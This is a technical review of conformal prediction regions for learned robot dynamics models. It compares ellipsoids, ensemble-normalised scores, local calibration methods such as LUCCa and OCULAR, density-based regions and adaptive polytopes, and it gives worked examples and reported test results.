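Minimum-volume regions were the smallest in 16 of 18 comparisons on nine real data sets, at coverage levels of 90% and 99%. The first row of the table suggests that refined predictions, as well as the shape of the regions, contribute to this advantage. With constant Gaussian noise, no region can be smaller than the covariance ellipsoid if the predictions are equally good, so the reduction from 5.43 to 5.11 probably comes mostly from the refined predictions. Some of the improvement in the other rows may also come from them.

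The local covariance reduced the side by 5% for the varying Gaussian noise. On the river data it increased the side by 45%, which multiplies the volume by about 20 in eight dimensions. Too few neighbours are a likely cause, and averaging with the overall covariance might have prevented the increase.

The single covariance also works less well at high coverage. Its ellipsoid was larger than the box on three of the nine real data sets at 90% coverage, and on six at 99%. The covariance mostly reflects typical errors, and the distribution of the rare large errors in these data seems to have a different shape.

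Henderson and colleagues use the input in a more limited way that does not need neighbours. They estimate one joint covariance matrix for the inputs and residuals, then use it to find the best linear prediction of the residual given the input, and the covariance of the error left after that prediction. The prediction shifts the centre of the ellipsoid, and the covariance of the remaining error gives its shape. Only the centre and the radius vary with the input, so the ellipsoid cannot be narrow in one direction on a dry road and in a different direction on ice.

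The radius depends on which of their two scores the engineer chooses. The first measures how unusual the input and residual are as a pair. An unusual input uses up part of the permitted distance, so the ellipsoid shrinks and can even be empty. An empty region makes sense for a monitor, since an extreme input is itself a reason for an alarm. It would be dangerous for a shield that checks whether every state in the region is safe, because an empty region always passes this check and the shield would allow any action. The second score subtracts the input's contribution to the distance. Its ellipsoid is never empty and grows for unusual inputs, up to the whole state space.

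They tested both on a smooth Gaussian time series, predicting three values from the previous six with 200 calibration examples. At a 90% target, the average volume was 1.54 for the first score, 0.895 for the second and 9.35 for the ball, with coverage between 90% and 90.5%. For Gaussian data of this size, theory predicts that about 2.3% of the first score's regions are empty. The comparison with the ball does not show how much of the reduction comes from using the input, since an ordinary covariance ellipsoid would also have been smaller than the ball.

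Xu and colleagues (2024) construct ellipsoids for a single long time series, where successive errors are not exchangeable. They estimate the covariance from past residuals and assume the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour does not change over time. According to Henderson and colleagues, this method did better in practice than copula-based regions, and its coverage given the past approaches the target as the series grows longer. The covariance does not depend on the current input.

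These comparisons mostly judge regions by average volume, which can favour regions with poor coverage at some inputs. In the ice example, the ellipses with the smallest average area at 90% average coverage cover 97% of transitions on the dry track and only 26% on ice. Their average area is 0.059 m·m/s, half that of the ellipses with 90% coverage on each surface. Covering transitions takes the most area where the errors are largest, so minimising the average area lowers coverage there. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that reducing volume aggressively can lower coverage at individual inputs. They saw no clear sign of this in a test with one predicted component, but their objective does not prevent it.

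## Dividing errors by the model's own uncertainty

Ellipsoids based on neighbouring data points estimate how large the errors are near a given state and action. Many transition models output their own estimate, a spread, along with the predicted next state. Dividing errors by this spread makes the region large where the model's uncertainty is high and small elsewhere. A poor spread gives regions of the wrong size at individual states, but average coverage still holds as long as the engineer fixes the formula for the spread before calibration.

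### Noise and lack of data

A model can be unsure because the system is noisy, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. On gravel, for example, the same state and action lead to a slightly different next state each time, and more data will not change that. A model can also be unsure because it lacks data, which is called epistemic uncertainty. If none of the recordings come from gravel, the prediction there may be far off, and recordings from gravel would improve it.

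Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, describe the usual way to represent both, a probabilistic ensemble. It consists of M networks that differ in their random starting weights. For a state and action x, network m predicts a mean f_m,j(x) and a noise variance σ²_m,j(x) for each component j. The ensemble's prediction is the average f̄_j of the M means. The ensemble variance measures how far the networks disagree,

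v_j(x) = (1/M) · Σ_m (f_m,j(x) − f̄_j(x))²,

and adding the average noise variance gives the total:

σ̂_j²(x) = (1/M) · Σ_m σ²_m,j(x) + v_j(x).

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the ensemble variances of all components to get one measure of disagreement. Some authors divide by M − 1 instead of M when computing the variances. If a score divides errors by the ensemble's standard deviation alone, this choice doesn't change the calibrated region, because multiplying the standard deviation by a constant divides the scores and the threshold by that same constant. If the score uses the total variance, dividing by M − 1 gives disagreement slightly more weight relative to noise.

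The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against treating uncertainty from lack of data and uncertainty from noise as interchangeable. Lack of data can be a reason to collect more or to restrict the robot's operation, while noise may require robust control however much data there is. A prediction region has to allow for both, so the total variance is the natural choice for setting its size.

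### Three scores from one spread

The simplest normalised score divides each component's error by its predicted standard deviation and takes the maximum:

s = max_j |r_j| / (σ̂_j(x) + ε_j).

The region is a box that allows an error of up to q · (σ̂_j(x) + ε_j) in component j. The score is again the scaled maximum, but the scales now depend on the state and action.

The small constant ε_j keeps the divisor away from zero. Suppose that in 12% of the cart's transitions the networks agree on the next position to within 0.0001 m, but the prediction is wrong by 0.01 m. Without the constant, these transitions score 100. At α = 10% they set the threshold to 100, so the region allows an error of 2 m wherever the predicted spread is 0.02 m. With ε = 0.005 m their score falls to about 2. The constant has the unit of its component, so each component needs its own. If the constants are much larger than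 the typical spreads, the score becomes a norm with fixed weights.

A second option keeps the correlations and uses the Mahalanobis distance with a predicted covariance matrix, which gives an ellipsoid whose size and direction can vary:

s = √(rᵀ Σ̂(x)⁻¹ r).

The covariance of the ensemble's predictions often can't be used on its own because it has no inverse. Five networks, for example, give a matrix of rank at most four, while a state with 17 components needs rank 17. Adding the predicted noise variances or a small constant to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible.

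The engineer can also use the ensemble variance itself as the score. This score contains no residual, so it does not depend on the next state. Its prediction region is the whole state space when the variance is below the threshold and empty when it is above. Such a region is useless for setting a margin, but the score can flag an unfamiliar state and action before the robot moves.

*Conformal Prediction for Ensembles* (Patel, Ochoa Rivera and Tewari, 2025) uses an ensemble without computing its spread. It scores each model separately and calibrates the resulting vector of scores, which gives smaller regions than merging the models' individual regions.

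### When the predicted spread is right, and when it is wrong

On the cart's ordinary track, the residual has the same distribution everywhere, so the region doesn't need to adapt, and an estimated spread only adds noise. If the spread is estimated from five networks with Gaussian predictions, an interval for one component has to be about 22% longer on average than one based on the exact standard deviation. With ten networks, it has to be about 8% longer.

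Normalisation can help on the partly icy track, where every error on ice is five times as large. If the predicted standard deviations on ice are also five times as large, the scores have the same distribution on both surfaces, and one threshold gives 90% coverage on each. But if the networks were trained without data from ice and extrapolate from the dry track in the same way, their predictions may be close together but wrong. The table shows the effect on the Mahalanobis score at α = 10%, when the covariance for the dry track is correct. Areas are in m·m/s.

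| Share of ice | Predicted spread on ice | Threshold | Coverage, dry | Coverage, ice | Area, dry | Area, ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 5 times the dry spread | 2.15 | 90% | 90% | 0.035 | 0.87 |
| 10% | same as dry | 2.86 | 98% | 15% | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 10% | a tenth of dry | 3.99 | almost 100% | 0.3% | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 20% | same as dry | 5.89 | almost 100% | 50% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 20% | a tenth of dry | 58.9 | almost 100% | 50% | 26 | 0.26 |

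When the ensemble's uncertainty is the same on ice as on the dry track, the result is the same as with a fixed covariance. When the networks agree more closely on ice than on the dry track, the result is worse. With 10% ice, the threshold can still come from the dry transitions, and the regions on ice almost never contain the true state. With 20% ice, so many transitions have huge scores that the threshold has to cover some of them, and it rises to 58.9. The region on the dry track then allows a position error of 1.18 m and has about 750 times the necessary area, while coverage on ice is still only 50%.

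A larger constant in the divisor limits this damage. Setting it to the dry track's own standard deviation reduces the area in the last row from 26 to 0.86. But the regions then adapt less when the spread is correct. In that case, with 20% ice, the same constant lowers coverage on ice from 90% to 68%.

The predicted spread has to be proportional to the real error, so ranking the errors correctly is not enough either. If the predicted spread on ice is 2.24 times the dry spread, the square root of the true ratio, the ensemble always assigns more uncertainty to the harder surface. But with 10% ice, coverage is 95% on the dry track and 45% on ice.

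### How well ensembles track the errors of dynamics models

*UNIQ* (2026) gives the usual argument for ensembles. Networks trained from different starting weights make similar predictions on inputs like their training data and diverge on others, so their disagreement indicates how unfamiliar an input is. The scale of the disagreement depends on the task, so *UNIQ* adds a conformal calibration step.

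Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested this on a published dynamics model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The model, by Chenhao Li, Andreas Krause and Marco Hutter, uses an ensemble of five members. Singh cut 20 non-overlapping trajectories from ten 20-second episodes. For predictions one step ahead, the average error was 8.3 times the average spread. Only 16% of the errors lay within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian model.

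Calibration completely corrects a spread that is too small by the same factor everywhere. But the factor needed to restore 68% coverage rose from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368, so a single threshold for all steps would give regions that are too large at early steps and too small at later ones.

Much of this growth comes from how the published code makes long predictions. It feeds the average of the five members' predictions back into every member, so they all continue from the same state and their disagreement cannot build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, only half the target.

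Each of the five members also shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so an error in the shared part affects them all alike. In Singh's own models, the squared error at one step was 7.6 times what the spread implied when members shared a network and 2.6 times when they were trained independently, though both figures come from only four trajectories. Independent training cannot remove the problem entirely, because all members still use the same kind of network and the same inputs. If friction affects the motion but none of the inputs reflects it, the members can all make similar predictions that ignore friction.

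The predicted noise variance had a separate fault. During training, the code draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and penalises its squared distance from the true value y. For a predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is smallest at σ = 0 whatever μ is. The average error was 1,827 times the average predicted noise. With such a divisor, the normalised score would depend mostly on the constant ε. Training on the Gaussian likelihood, which the code contains but does not use, recovered the noise level almost exactly on synthetic data.

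The spread ranked the errors much better than it matched their size. One step ahead, the rank correlation between spread and error was 0.83 over the 20 trajectories. The ordinary correlation was 0.99, which suggests the two were nearly proportional, though with 20 points a few large values can produce a correlation that high. At 100 steps the rank correlation was 0.90, partly because both spread and error grow with the look-ahead time, but the spread also predicted the error better than the step number did.

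Singh then rescaled the spread separately for each look-ahead time, fitting the factor on nine episodes and testing it on the tenth. Coverage within one standard deviation was close to 68% at every look-ahead time. At 100 steps, coverage within two standard deviations was only 84%, compared with 95% for a Gaussian, because the errors had heavy tails. An engineer who needs 95% coverage should therefore compute the threshold directly at the 95% level, which requires at least 19 calibration episodes.

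On episodes held out from training, average coverage at 100 steps was 67%, but only 72 of 180 individual checks across all look-ahead times came within ten percentage points of the target. All these results come from one robot walking with one gait, and Singh did not train a controller on the corrected spread.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) suggests that the ranking can fail away from the training data. It examines models that predict learned image features instead of physical states. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from the task policy and 0.027 when they were random. The correlation fell when either the starting situation or the actions were less familiar.

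Berger and colleagues found a related failure over long predictions in the recurrent state space model, the architecture behind the Dreamer family of learning agents. They trained it on four simulated tasks with five random seeds each and let it predict 50 steps ahead. From an unfamiliar start, the predictions tended to drift back to states that were common in training. The ensemble's disagreement shrank there, although the real system was in a different state. In contrast, an ensemble that predicted the physical state of the simulated HalfCheetah robot became unstable over long predictions, and its disagreement stayed high. This comparison is qualitative, and Berger and colleagues present it as an observation.

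Planning makes such failures more likely to matter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that optimising a policy against a learned model favours actions with good predicted outcomes, which can include actions whose outcomes the model predicts badly. A shield with a normalised score allows more actions where the predicted spread is small, even where that spread is too small.

### LUCCa: a separate correction for each part of the state-action space

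If the predicted spread is wrong by different factors in different regions, the engineer can correct it separately in each region. Marques and Berenson's 2024 method, LUCCa (Local Uncertainty Conformal Calibration), does this for a model that predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state.

1. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of each calibration transition from its predicted mean, using the predicted covariance.
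2. Split the calibration transitions at random into two parts.
3. On one part, fit a decision tree that predicts this distance from the state and action. The tree divides the state-action space into boxes, called leaves, within which the distances are similar.
4. On the other part, compute the threshold q_k for each leaf k at the full level α.
5. For a new state and action, find the leaf and multiply the predicted covariance by ξ_k = q_k² / χ², where χ² is the 1 − α quantile of the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom.

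The 90% ellipsoid of the rescaled Gaussian is then exactly the conformal region, so a planner that already works with Gaussian predictions needs no other change. For the cart, the 90% χ² quantile is 4.605, so a leaf with a threshold of 4.29 has a factor of 4, which doubles the ellipse's width in every direction. The model's own uncertainty was accurate where the factor is near 1, and the model is unreliable where the factor is far above 1.

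In the icy example, a tree that separates the two surfaces produces the areas in the first row of the table, regardless of the spread the ensemble predicts on ice. If the networks' predictions on ice are ten times too close together, the threshold for ice rises to 107 and the one for the dry track stays at 2.15. Within each leaf, the factor corrects only the size of the ellipsoid, and the model still determines its shape and centre.

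Each leaf needs enough data to set its own threshold. At α = 10%, a leaf with fewer than nine transitions for this purpose has an infinite region. The tree in the LUCCa experiments could be 13 levels deep, which allows up to 8,192 leaves, but it split only groups of at least 40 transitions.

Marques and Berenson tested LUCCa on a simulated double integrator, a point that moves in a plane under controlled acceleration and whose state consists of two positions and two velocities. In some areas, which represent a slippery surface, the point moved 30% further for a given velocity and its acceleration was 30% stronger. The model did not include this change. At every step, a planner sampled 4,096 action sequences, looked eight steps ahead, and penalised sequences whose 90% regions touched an obstacle.

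On each of four maps, the planner made 30 runs with LUCCa and 30 with the model's uncalibrated covariance. Collision rates were between 0 and 0.03 with LUCCa and between 0.30 and 0.83 without it. On the map with an L-shaped turn, one of the 30 LUCCa runs ended in a collision, compared with 24 of the 30 uncalibrated runs. Even zero collisions in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%, but the methods differ by far more than that. The LUCCa runs were often slower. On the L-shaped map they took 24% more steps than the uncalibrated runs that reached the goal, partly because the planner also penalised large covariances and so slowed down on the slippery surface.

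The guarantee covers only the first of the eight steps. For later steps, LUCCa feeds the enlarged covariance back into the model and enlarges it again, so a factor of 4 at every step multiplies the variance from the first step by 4⁸, or about 65,000, by the eighth. This growth makes the later regions conservative and limits how far ahead the planner can look before every plan seems unsafe. In tests from four starting conditions, the regions contained at least 90% of the simulated states at every step. Marques and Berenson prove a guarantee for all steps under stronger conditions, but these include having as many control inputs as state components, and the double integrator has two inputs and four state components.

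### OCULAR: local factors compared with a single factor

The LUCCa experiments do not show whether the improvement came from calibration itself or from calibrating locally. Marques and Berenson separate the two effects in a comparison for their 2026 method, OCULAR. LUCCa's tree uses the robot's position on the map, so it needs calibration data from every new map. OCULAR replaces the position with the camera's view of the ground ahead, which an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input, reduces to six numbers. The tree divides the data by velocity, action and these six numbers, so a robot that has crossed ice in one place can use the same factor for ice somewhere else.

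The tests again used the double integrator with a slippery surface, on four maps, with α = 10%. The "single factor" method is ordinary split conformal prediction with the Mahalanobis score and one threshold for the whole map. The single factor method and LUCCa used calibration data from the test map, while OCULAR used only data from the other three maps. The table gives the range over the four maps. Volumes are medians relative to an oracle.

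| Method | Coverage, normal surface | Coverage, slippery | Volume, normal surface | Volume, slippery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 90% | 6% | 0.99–1.00 | 0.02 |
| Single factor | 100% | 62–72% | 40–53 | 0.67–0.89 |
| LUCCa | 91% | 93–94% | 1.06–1.11 | 1.11–1.14 |
| OCULAR | 91% | 91–94% | 1.00–1.05 | 1.11–1.15 |

For every test transition, the oracle uses the true dynamics to find the smallest factor by which the predicted covariance can be multiplied to give 90% coverage. A relative volume of 1 is therefore the best that any rescaling of the same ellipsoid can achieve. The single factor is too small on the slippery surface, and on the normal one it gives 40 to 53 times the oracle's volume. In four dimensions, this makes the ellipsoid about 2.5 to 2.7 times too long in every direction.

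A region smaller than the oracle is possible because the oracle keeps the model's wrong centre. In this simulation, the slippery surface shifts the next state by an amount that depends on the velocity and the action, without adding noise. A model that had learned this shift would need only an ellipsoid of the uncalibrated size, which has 0.02 times the oracle's volume. Rescaling covers this predictable error by enlarging the region, so retraining the model on data from the slippery surface would be better where possible.

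The single factor did worst in planning. With it, none of the 30 runs on any map reached the goal without a collision, while LUCCa and OCULAR succeeded in every run. Without calibration, success ranged from 0 to 33%. The single factor's larger regions led to more collisions than no calibration because the planner only penalised unsafe plans and did not forbid them. The regions were so large that every sampled plan touched an obstacle, so all plans received the same penalty and the planner headed for the goal. A volume ratio of 50 in four dimensions corresponds to a factor of about 7 on the covariance. If the planner applies this factor at each of nine steps, the variance from the first step grows about 40 million times. LUCCa and OCULAR let the planner reduce the factor by slowing down.

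The difference was smaller in a second test, which used a simulated camera on three snowy roads. The uncalibrated regions covered 57% of transitions on ice. With a single factor, coverage there was 86% to 93%, and the regions on the normal surface had 3.1 to 4.7 times the oracle's volume. Local factors again kept coverage above 90%, with regions at most 1.15 times the oracle's volume.

Local calibration works only if the tree's inputs distinguish the places where the model errs. When Marques and Berenson removed the camera information from OCULAR and left only velocity and action, the volume on the normal surface rose to between 58 and 61 times the oracle's, and coverage on the slippery surface was 89% to 91%. The guarantee holds on average within each leaf, so in a leaf with mostly dry ground and a little ice, the prediction regions can miss most of the icy transitions.

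OCULAR also needs calibration data with the same mix of views, velocities and actions as the new transitions, and it assumes that surfaces that look alike have the same effect everywhere. If the calibration data contain no ice, the tree assigns an icy road to a leaf formed from other surfaces, whose factor was computed without any data from ice. In these experiments, both the calibration and the test transitions came from regular grids of positions, velocities and actions. A planner visits some parts of a leaf more often than others, so coverage during planning can differ from coverage on the grid. Marques and Berenson also report that some settings of the autoencoder and the tree produce poor divisions, with coverage below the target.

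The 2026 paper prints the scaling factor as q_k / χ², without squaring q_k. The squared form from 2024 is correct when q_k is a threshold on the distance itself, because the chi-square quantile refers to the squared distance.

### SODA-MPC: ensemble variance as a warning

Without calibration data, the engineer can still use the ensemble to recognise unfamiliar situations. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops a simulated trajectory once the largest distance between any two members' predictions exceeds a fixed limit. Without this step, the method's policy did worse than the baseline it was meant to improve. With a fixed limit alone, the engineer cannot control how often trajectories are stopped in familiar situations.

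*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) sets the limit by conformal prediction. Its method, SODA-MPC, controls a car approaching a pedestrian on a crossing. Ten small networks each predict the pedestrian's next position from the last 14 positions. The score is the largest singular value of the covariance matrix of the ten predictions, which is their variance in the direction where they disagree most. While the score is below the limit, the car plans around the average prediction. When the score is above the limit, the car avoids every point the pedestrian could reach at a top speed of 4.5 m/s.

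The threshold was the 97th smallest of 100 calibration scores, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 4/101, or about 4%. Contreras and colleagues tested the detector on ten recorded pedestrian paths and on ten altered versions in which the pedestrian suddenly runs towards the car. The detector gave 12 false alarms in 270 checks of normal behaviour (4.4%) and detected the altered behaviour in 210 of 230 checks (91.3%).

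All 20 misses occurred at the first two checks after the pedestrian changed direction, two in each of the ten runs. The detector therefore registered the change in every run, but only after about half a second, in which time a pedestrian at top speed covers about two metres. The car still avoided every collision. A planner based on the fixed balls of Lindemann and colleagues passed the ordinary pedestrians equally often, in 60% of runs, but did not avoid collisions with the running ones.

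Contreras and colleagues calibrated on one data point from each of 100 trajectories and trained on the other points of the same trajectories. Successive inputs share 13 of their 14 positions, so the training data contained inputs almost identical to the calibration inputs. The networks' disagreement may therefore be lower on the calibration points than on a new pedestrian, which would raise the false-alarm rate. The measured rate of 4.4% shows no large effect, perhaps because such small networks memorise little, but it comes from only ten paths.

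The guarantee covers false alarms but not detection. The score does not use the pedestrian's observed next position, so members that agree on a wrong prediction raise no alarm at that step. Normalised scores have the opposite weakness, because a large predicted spread can prevent an alarm even when the observed error is large.

Contreras and colleagues also applied the idea to Trajectron++, a large trajectory predictor, using its predicted covariances in place of an ensemble's disagreement. They set the false-alarm rate to about 4% per prediction but flagged a trajectory if any prediction's score exceeded the threshold. This detected 211 of 230 altered trajectories (91.7%) and flagged 869 of 6,230 normal ones (13.9%). To control the rate per trajectory, they could have calibrated the threshold on the largest score in each trajectory.

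## Regions that are neither boxes nor ellipsoids

Local factors can correct the size of an ellipsoid, but some errors have a shape that neither ellipsoids nor boxes fit. Suppose the cart's wheels grip in half of its transitions and slip in the other half, and nothing in the state shows which will happen. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average of the two outcomes, so the next state is almost never close to the prediction. The cart ends up 0.1 m further along and 1 m/s faster than predicted when the wheels grip, and 0.1 m short and 1 m/s slower when they slip. With the cart's usual covariance around each outcome, the residuals form two separate clusters. Contact can have the same effect, for example if a walking robot's foot only sometimes reaches the ground within the time step.

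Two ellipses, one around each cluster, cover 90% of these transitions with a total area of 0.069 m·m/s. A single ellipse based on the covariance of all the residuals needs 0.152, and the box from the scaled maximum needs 0.675. The single ellipse and the box both include the area around the predicted state, where the cart almost never ends up. Choosing the ellipse by volume instead of covariance would not exclude this area, because any ellipse that covers both clusters also covers the gap between them.

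Prediction errors can be one-sided, and *AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the examples of a damaged tyre on a ground vehicle and strong wind acting on a drone. Suppose damage makes a robot overshoot its prediction in two components by independent, exponentially distributed amounts with mean 1. A square centred on the prediction needs an area of 35 to cover 90% of the errors, but errors fall in only one quarter of it. The smallest region with 90% coverage is a triangle with an area of 7.6.

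### Density level sets

If the residuals have a probability density f, the smallest region with coverage 1 − α is a density level set,

{r : f(r) ≥ t},

with t chosen so that the set has probability 1 − α. Any other region with the same probability must leave out part of this set and include points outside it instead. The points it adds have a lower density than those it leaves out, so it needs more volume to collect the same probability. In the overshoot example, the density depends only on the sum of the two errors, which is why the level set is a triangle. Units have no effect on the result. Converting metres to centimetres divides the density by 100 everywhere, so the ranking of the residuals stays the same.

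The smallest region may not be the safest, because it can exclude a rare outcome entirely. If the cart's wheels slip in fewer than 5% of transitions, the smallest 90% region contains no part of the slip cluster, because even the centre of that cluster is less dense than the outer part of the other cluster. A shield that relies on this region therefore does not account for slipping.

In practice the engineer has to estimate the density on separate data, like any fitted part of a score. Many models predict a density f̂(y | x) for the next state y at each state and action x, and the simplest score is −f̂(y | x). Dheur, Fontana and colleagues (2025) call this method DR-CP in *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression*. It applies the same density threshold at every state and action. If the predicted densities are right, the resulting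 regions have the smallest average volume but uneven coverage. On the partly icy track, its ellipses have the smallest average area but miss most of the icy transitions. Where the density never reaches the threshold, the region is empty, and a shield would allow any action.

A related score, C-HDR, avoids both problems when the model is accurate. It is the total probability that the model assigns to next states with higher predicted density than the observed one. If the predicted densities are correct, the score is uniformly distributed at every state and action, so one threshold gives 90% coverage both on ice and on the dry track. For Gaussian predictions, the score ranks next states at a given input in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance.

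Dheur and colleagues apply the same conversion to any other score. The engineer draws K next states from the model and computes their scores. The new score is the share of these that are no higher than the observed state's score. Like a normalised score, this conversion fails when the model is overconfident on ice.

### Five other constructions

A convex polytope is a region with flat sides, called facets, and no dents, such as a triangle or a cube. Tumu and colleagues estimate the density of past residuals by placing a small Gaussian bump on each one, draw samples from this estimate, and keep the fraction 1 − α with the highest estimated density. They then compute the convex hull of these samples, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. Each facet has a direction a_j and an offset b_j, and the score of a residual r is s = max_j (a_j · r − b_j), which is negative inside the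 hull and positive outside. If the directions have length one, a threshold q moves every facet outwards by q, so the choice of units matters again unless the engineer first standardises the components. A polytope fits one-sided errors well, but it also covers the empty space between clusters. For the cart that grips or slips, the hull of the two ellipses has an area of 0.143 m·m/s, barely less than that of the single ellipse.

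A kernel score compares a new residual with earlier ones using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two residuals are. Meyer and Xu (2026), in *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction*, define it as s(r) = k(r, r) − k(r)ᵀ(K + γI)⁻¹k(r). K contains the similarities among the earlier residuals, k(r) contains the similarities between r and each of them, and γ > 0 controls the smoothing. All similarities are centred. The score is low where earlier residuals are dense and along directions in which they vary widely. The prediction region can therefore bend or split into parts, and in general it is neither a density level set nor an ellipsoid. If the kernel is the ordinary dot product, the score reduces to a Mahalanobis distance. With the bell-shaped kernel that Meyer and Xu use, the score levels off far from the earlier residuals, so it barely distinguishes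 large errors from even larger ones.

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that transforms a standard Gaussian vector z into a possible next state y = g(z; x). Dheur and colleagues' method, L-CP, uses the length of the recovered vector, ‖g⁻¹(y; x)‖, as the score. The region is the image under g of a ball of radius q, and its shape can change with the state and action. The score is the Mahalanobis distance when g multiplies z by the matrix L and adds the prediction. Because g is continuous, the region is always connected, so if it covers two separate clusters, it also includes at least a thin bridge between them.

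Optimal transport finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the lowest total transport cost. In 2025, Klein and colleagues and Thurin and colleagues independently used it to rank residuals. Their methods use optimal transport to match past residuals to points of a reference distribution, such as a uniform distribution on a ball, and score each residual by the distance of its matched point from the ball's centre. Residuals near the middle of the cloud of residuals therefore get low scores and those at its edge get high ones, and the prediction region can follow an irregular outline.

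The last construction needs only a model that can generate samples, such as a diffusion model. Probabilistic conformal prediction (PCP) draws L possible next states and scores the observed state by its distance to the nearest one. The region is a union of L balls of radius q, which can split into separate parts. With a Euclidean distance, units matter as much as they do for a single ball. The radius is also the same for every input, so the total volume has an upper limit and the balls can be too small where the next state is very uncertain. C-PCP (Dheur et al.) corrects this by applying the conversion described above, which lets the radius vary with the input.

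### Volume, coverage and computing time in tests

Density level sets are optimal only if the density estimate is good. Meyer and Xu compared scores on simulated data with two outputs and non-Gaussian noise. With a neural network as the predictor, the regions had the following areas.

| Score | Area at 90% | Area at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni box | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.53 | 1.56 |
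| Optimal transport | 0.52 | 1.25 |
| Estimated density only | 0.57 | 1.30 |
| Kernel score | 0.48 | 1.04 |

At 90%, the level set of the estimated density was larger than the ellipse, probably because the kernel's width, half the median distance between residuals, blurs the details of the distribution. The kernel score used the same width, so its advantage comes from accounting for the directions of the errors. The ellipse did worst at 99%, where rare errors determine its size.

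On real data, Meyer and Xu used the residuals of a linear model. At 99% coverage, the kernel region had 70% of the ellipsoid's volume for housing data with two outputs and 12% for blog data with four. A linear model leaves predictable structure in its residuals, so these reductions might be smaller with a more accurate model.

The evidence for flows is less consistent. Lee, Xu and Xie (2026), in *Flow-Based Conformal Prediction for Multi-Dimensional Time Series*, train a flow on prediction errors given the recent past. On eight wind series with a 95% coverage target, their regions had an average volume of 19.4, compared with 205.5 for an ellipsoid method designed for time series. This is equivalent to a reduction of about 26% in width per dimension. An optimal-transport method had an average volume of 1,280 but only 92.7% coverage. On four wind series, however, another flow method, CONTRA,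 had an average volume of 789,000, compared with 3.43 for the flow of Lee and colleagues. The results evidently depend heavily on how the flow is trained and what input it receives.

Lee and colleagues report the smallest volumes only among methods that reached 95% coverage. For four solar series, ellipsoids based on neighbouring data had a volume of 1.87, against 4.18 for the flow regions, but their coverage was 94.8%. The flow method takes its radius from the theoretical distribution of a Gaussian vector's length instead of using a conformal threshold, so its coverage depends on the accuracy of the flow. An engineer with exchangeable calibration transitions can avoid this dependence by computing the threshold from the scores of those transitions, as L-CP does.

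Dheur and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with nine methods on 13 data sets. The data sets had 7,207 to 50,000 examples, two to 16 outputs and up to 279 inputs, and none concerned robot dynamics. They ran the tests with a flow, a random forest and a mixture of Gaussians as the predictive model. The table gives the results for the flow, which were similar to those for the other two models.

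| Method | Region | Coverage at individual inputs | Median volume | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals, CopulaCPTS | box | intermediate | large | shortest |
| DR-CP | density level set | poor | small | short |
| C-HDR | density level set | good | small | long |
| PCP | union of balls | poor | largest | long |
| C-PCP | union of balls | good | slightly larger than C-HDR | long |
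| L-CP | image of a ball | good | slightly larger than C-HDR | short |

The two remaining methods, HD-PCP and STDQR, also use unions of balls but concentrate them where the density is high. Their coverage at individual inputs was also poor, although all nine methods reached the target coverage on average.

DR-CP had the smallest mean volume, but C-HDR had a smaller median volume. The mean depends heavily on a few very uncertain inputs, and DR-CP produces smaller regions for those inputs, which contain the true outcome less often.

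The methods that draw samples typically took 100 to 200 times as long as the others when they drew 100 samples for each purpose. L-CP avoids this delay because it only has to run the flow backwards once for each observed state. Its short computing time and good coverage at individual inputs make it the most attractive of the nine methods for a robot that must decide quickly, provided that the prediction errors do not form separate clusters.

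### AdaptNC: refitting the polytope as conditions change

All these scores stay fixed after calibration, but damage or wear can change the shape of the errors during operation. AdaptNC, by Tumu and colleagues, therefore updates both the polytope and the threshold.

The threshold changes after every step, following DtACI, a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2024. Several copies of a simple rule run side by side. Each has its own miscoverage level a and adjusts it by

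a ← a + γ(α − e),

where e is 1 if the region missed the observed state and 0 otherwise. With α = 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 4.5 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.5, so the level stays in balance only if one transition in ten is a miss. The copies have different step sizes γ. DtACI averages their levels, giving more weight to copies that have recently done well, and takes the corresponding quantile of recent scores as the threshold.

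AdaptNC also refits the polytope every 20 or 100 steps. It weights past residuals by age, and the same step sizes determine how fast the weights fall. If the copy with γ = 0.05 dominates, a residual's weight halves about every 14 steps. When conditions change quickly, copies with large step sizes tend to do better, so the fit relies more on recent data.

A new polytope gives the same residuals different scores, so DtACI's current level may no longer suit the new scores. Tumu and colleagues call the resulting jump in coverage errors "coverage shock". To reduce it, AdaptNC rescores the most recent observations with the new polytope, restarts DtACI, and reruns the threshold updates on them before making the next prediction.

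The tests used three simulated systems, each with 50 runs of 6,000 steps and a target coverage of 90%. In the first, a robot estimates its position from the strength of wireless signals, which has fluctuations that the robot's model does not include. In the second, the task is to predict the paths of eight agents that gradually start to react to more distant agents. In the third, it is to predict the position of a multirotor whose actuators slowly degrade. All regions are two-dimensional, and the table gives coverage followed by average area in m².

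| Method | Wireless localisation | Eight agents | Multirotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptNC | 90.6%, 27.8 | 91.6%, 43.6 | 92.5%, 0.04 |
| AdaptNC without replay | 94.8%, 38.6 | 87.9%, 73.5 | 80.1%, 0.07 |
| DtACI, threshold only | 92.2%, 43.1 | 80.0%, 52.7 | 87.4%, 0.44 |
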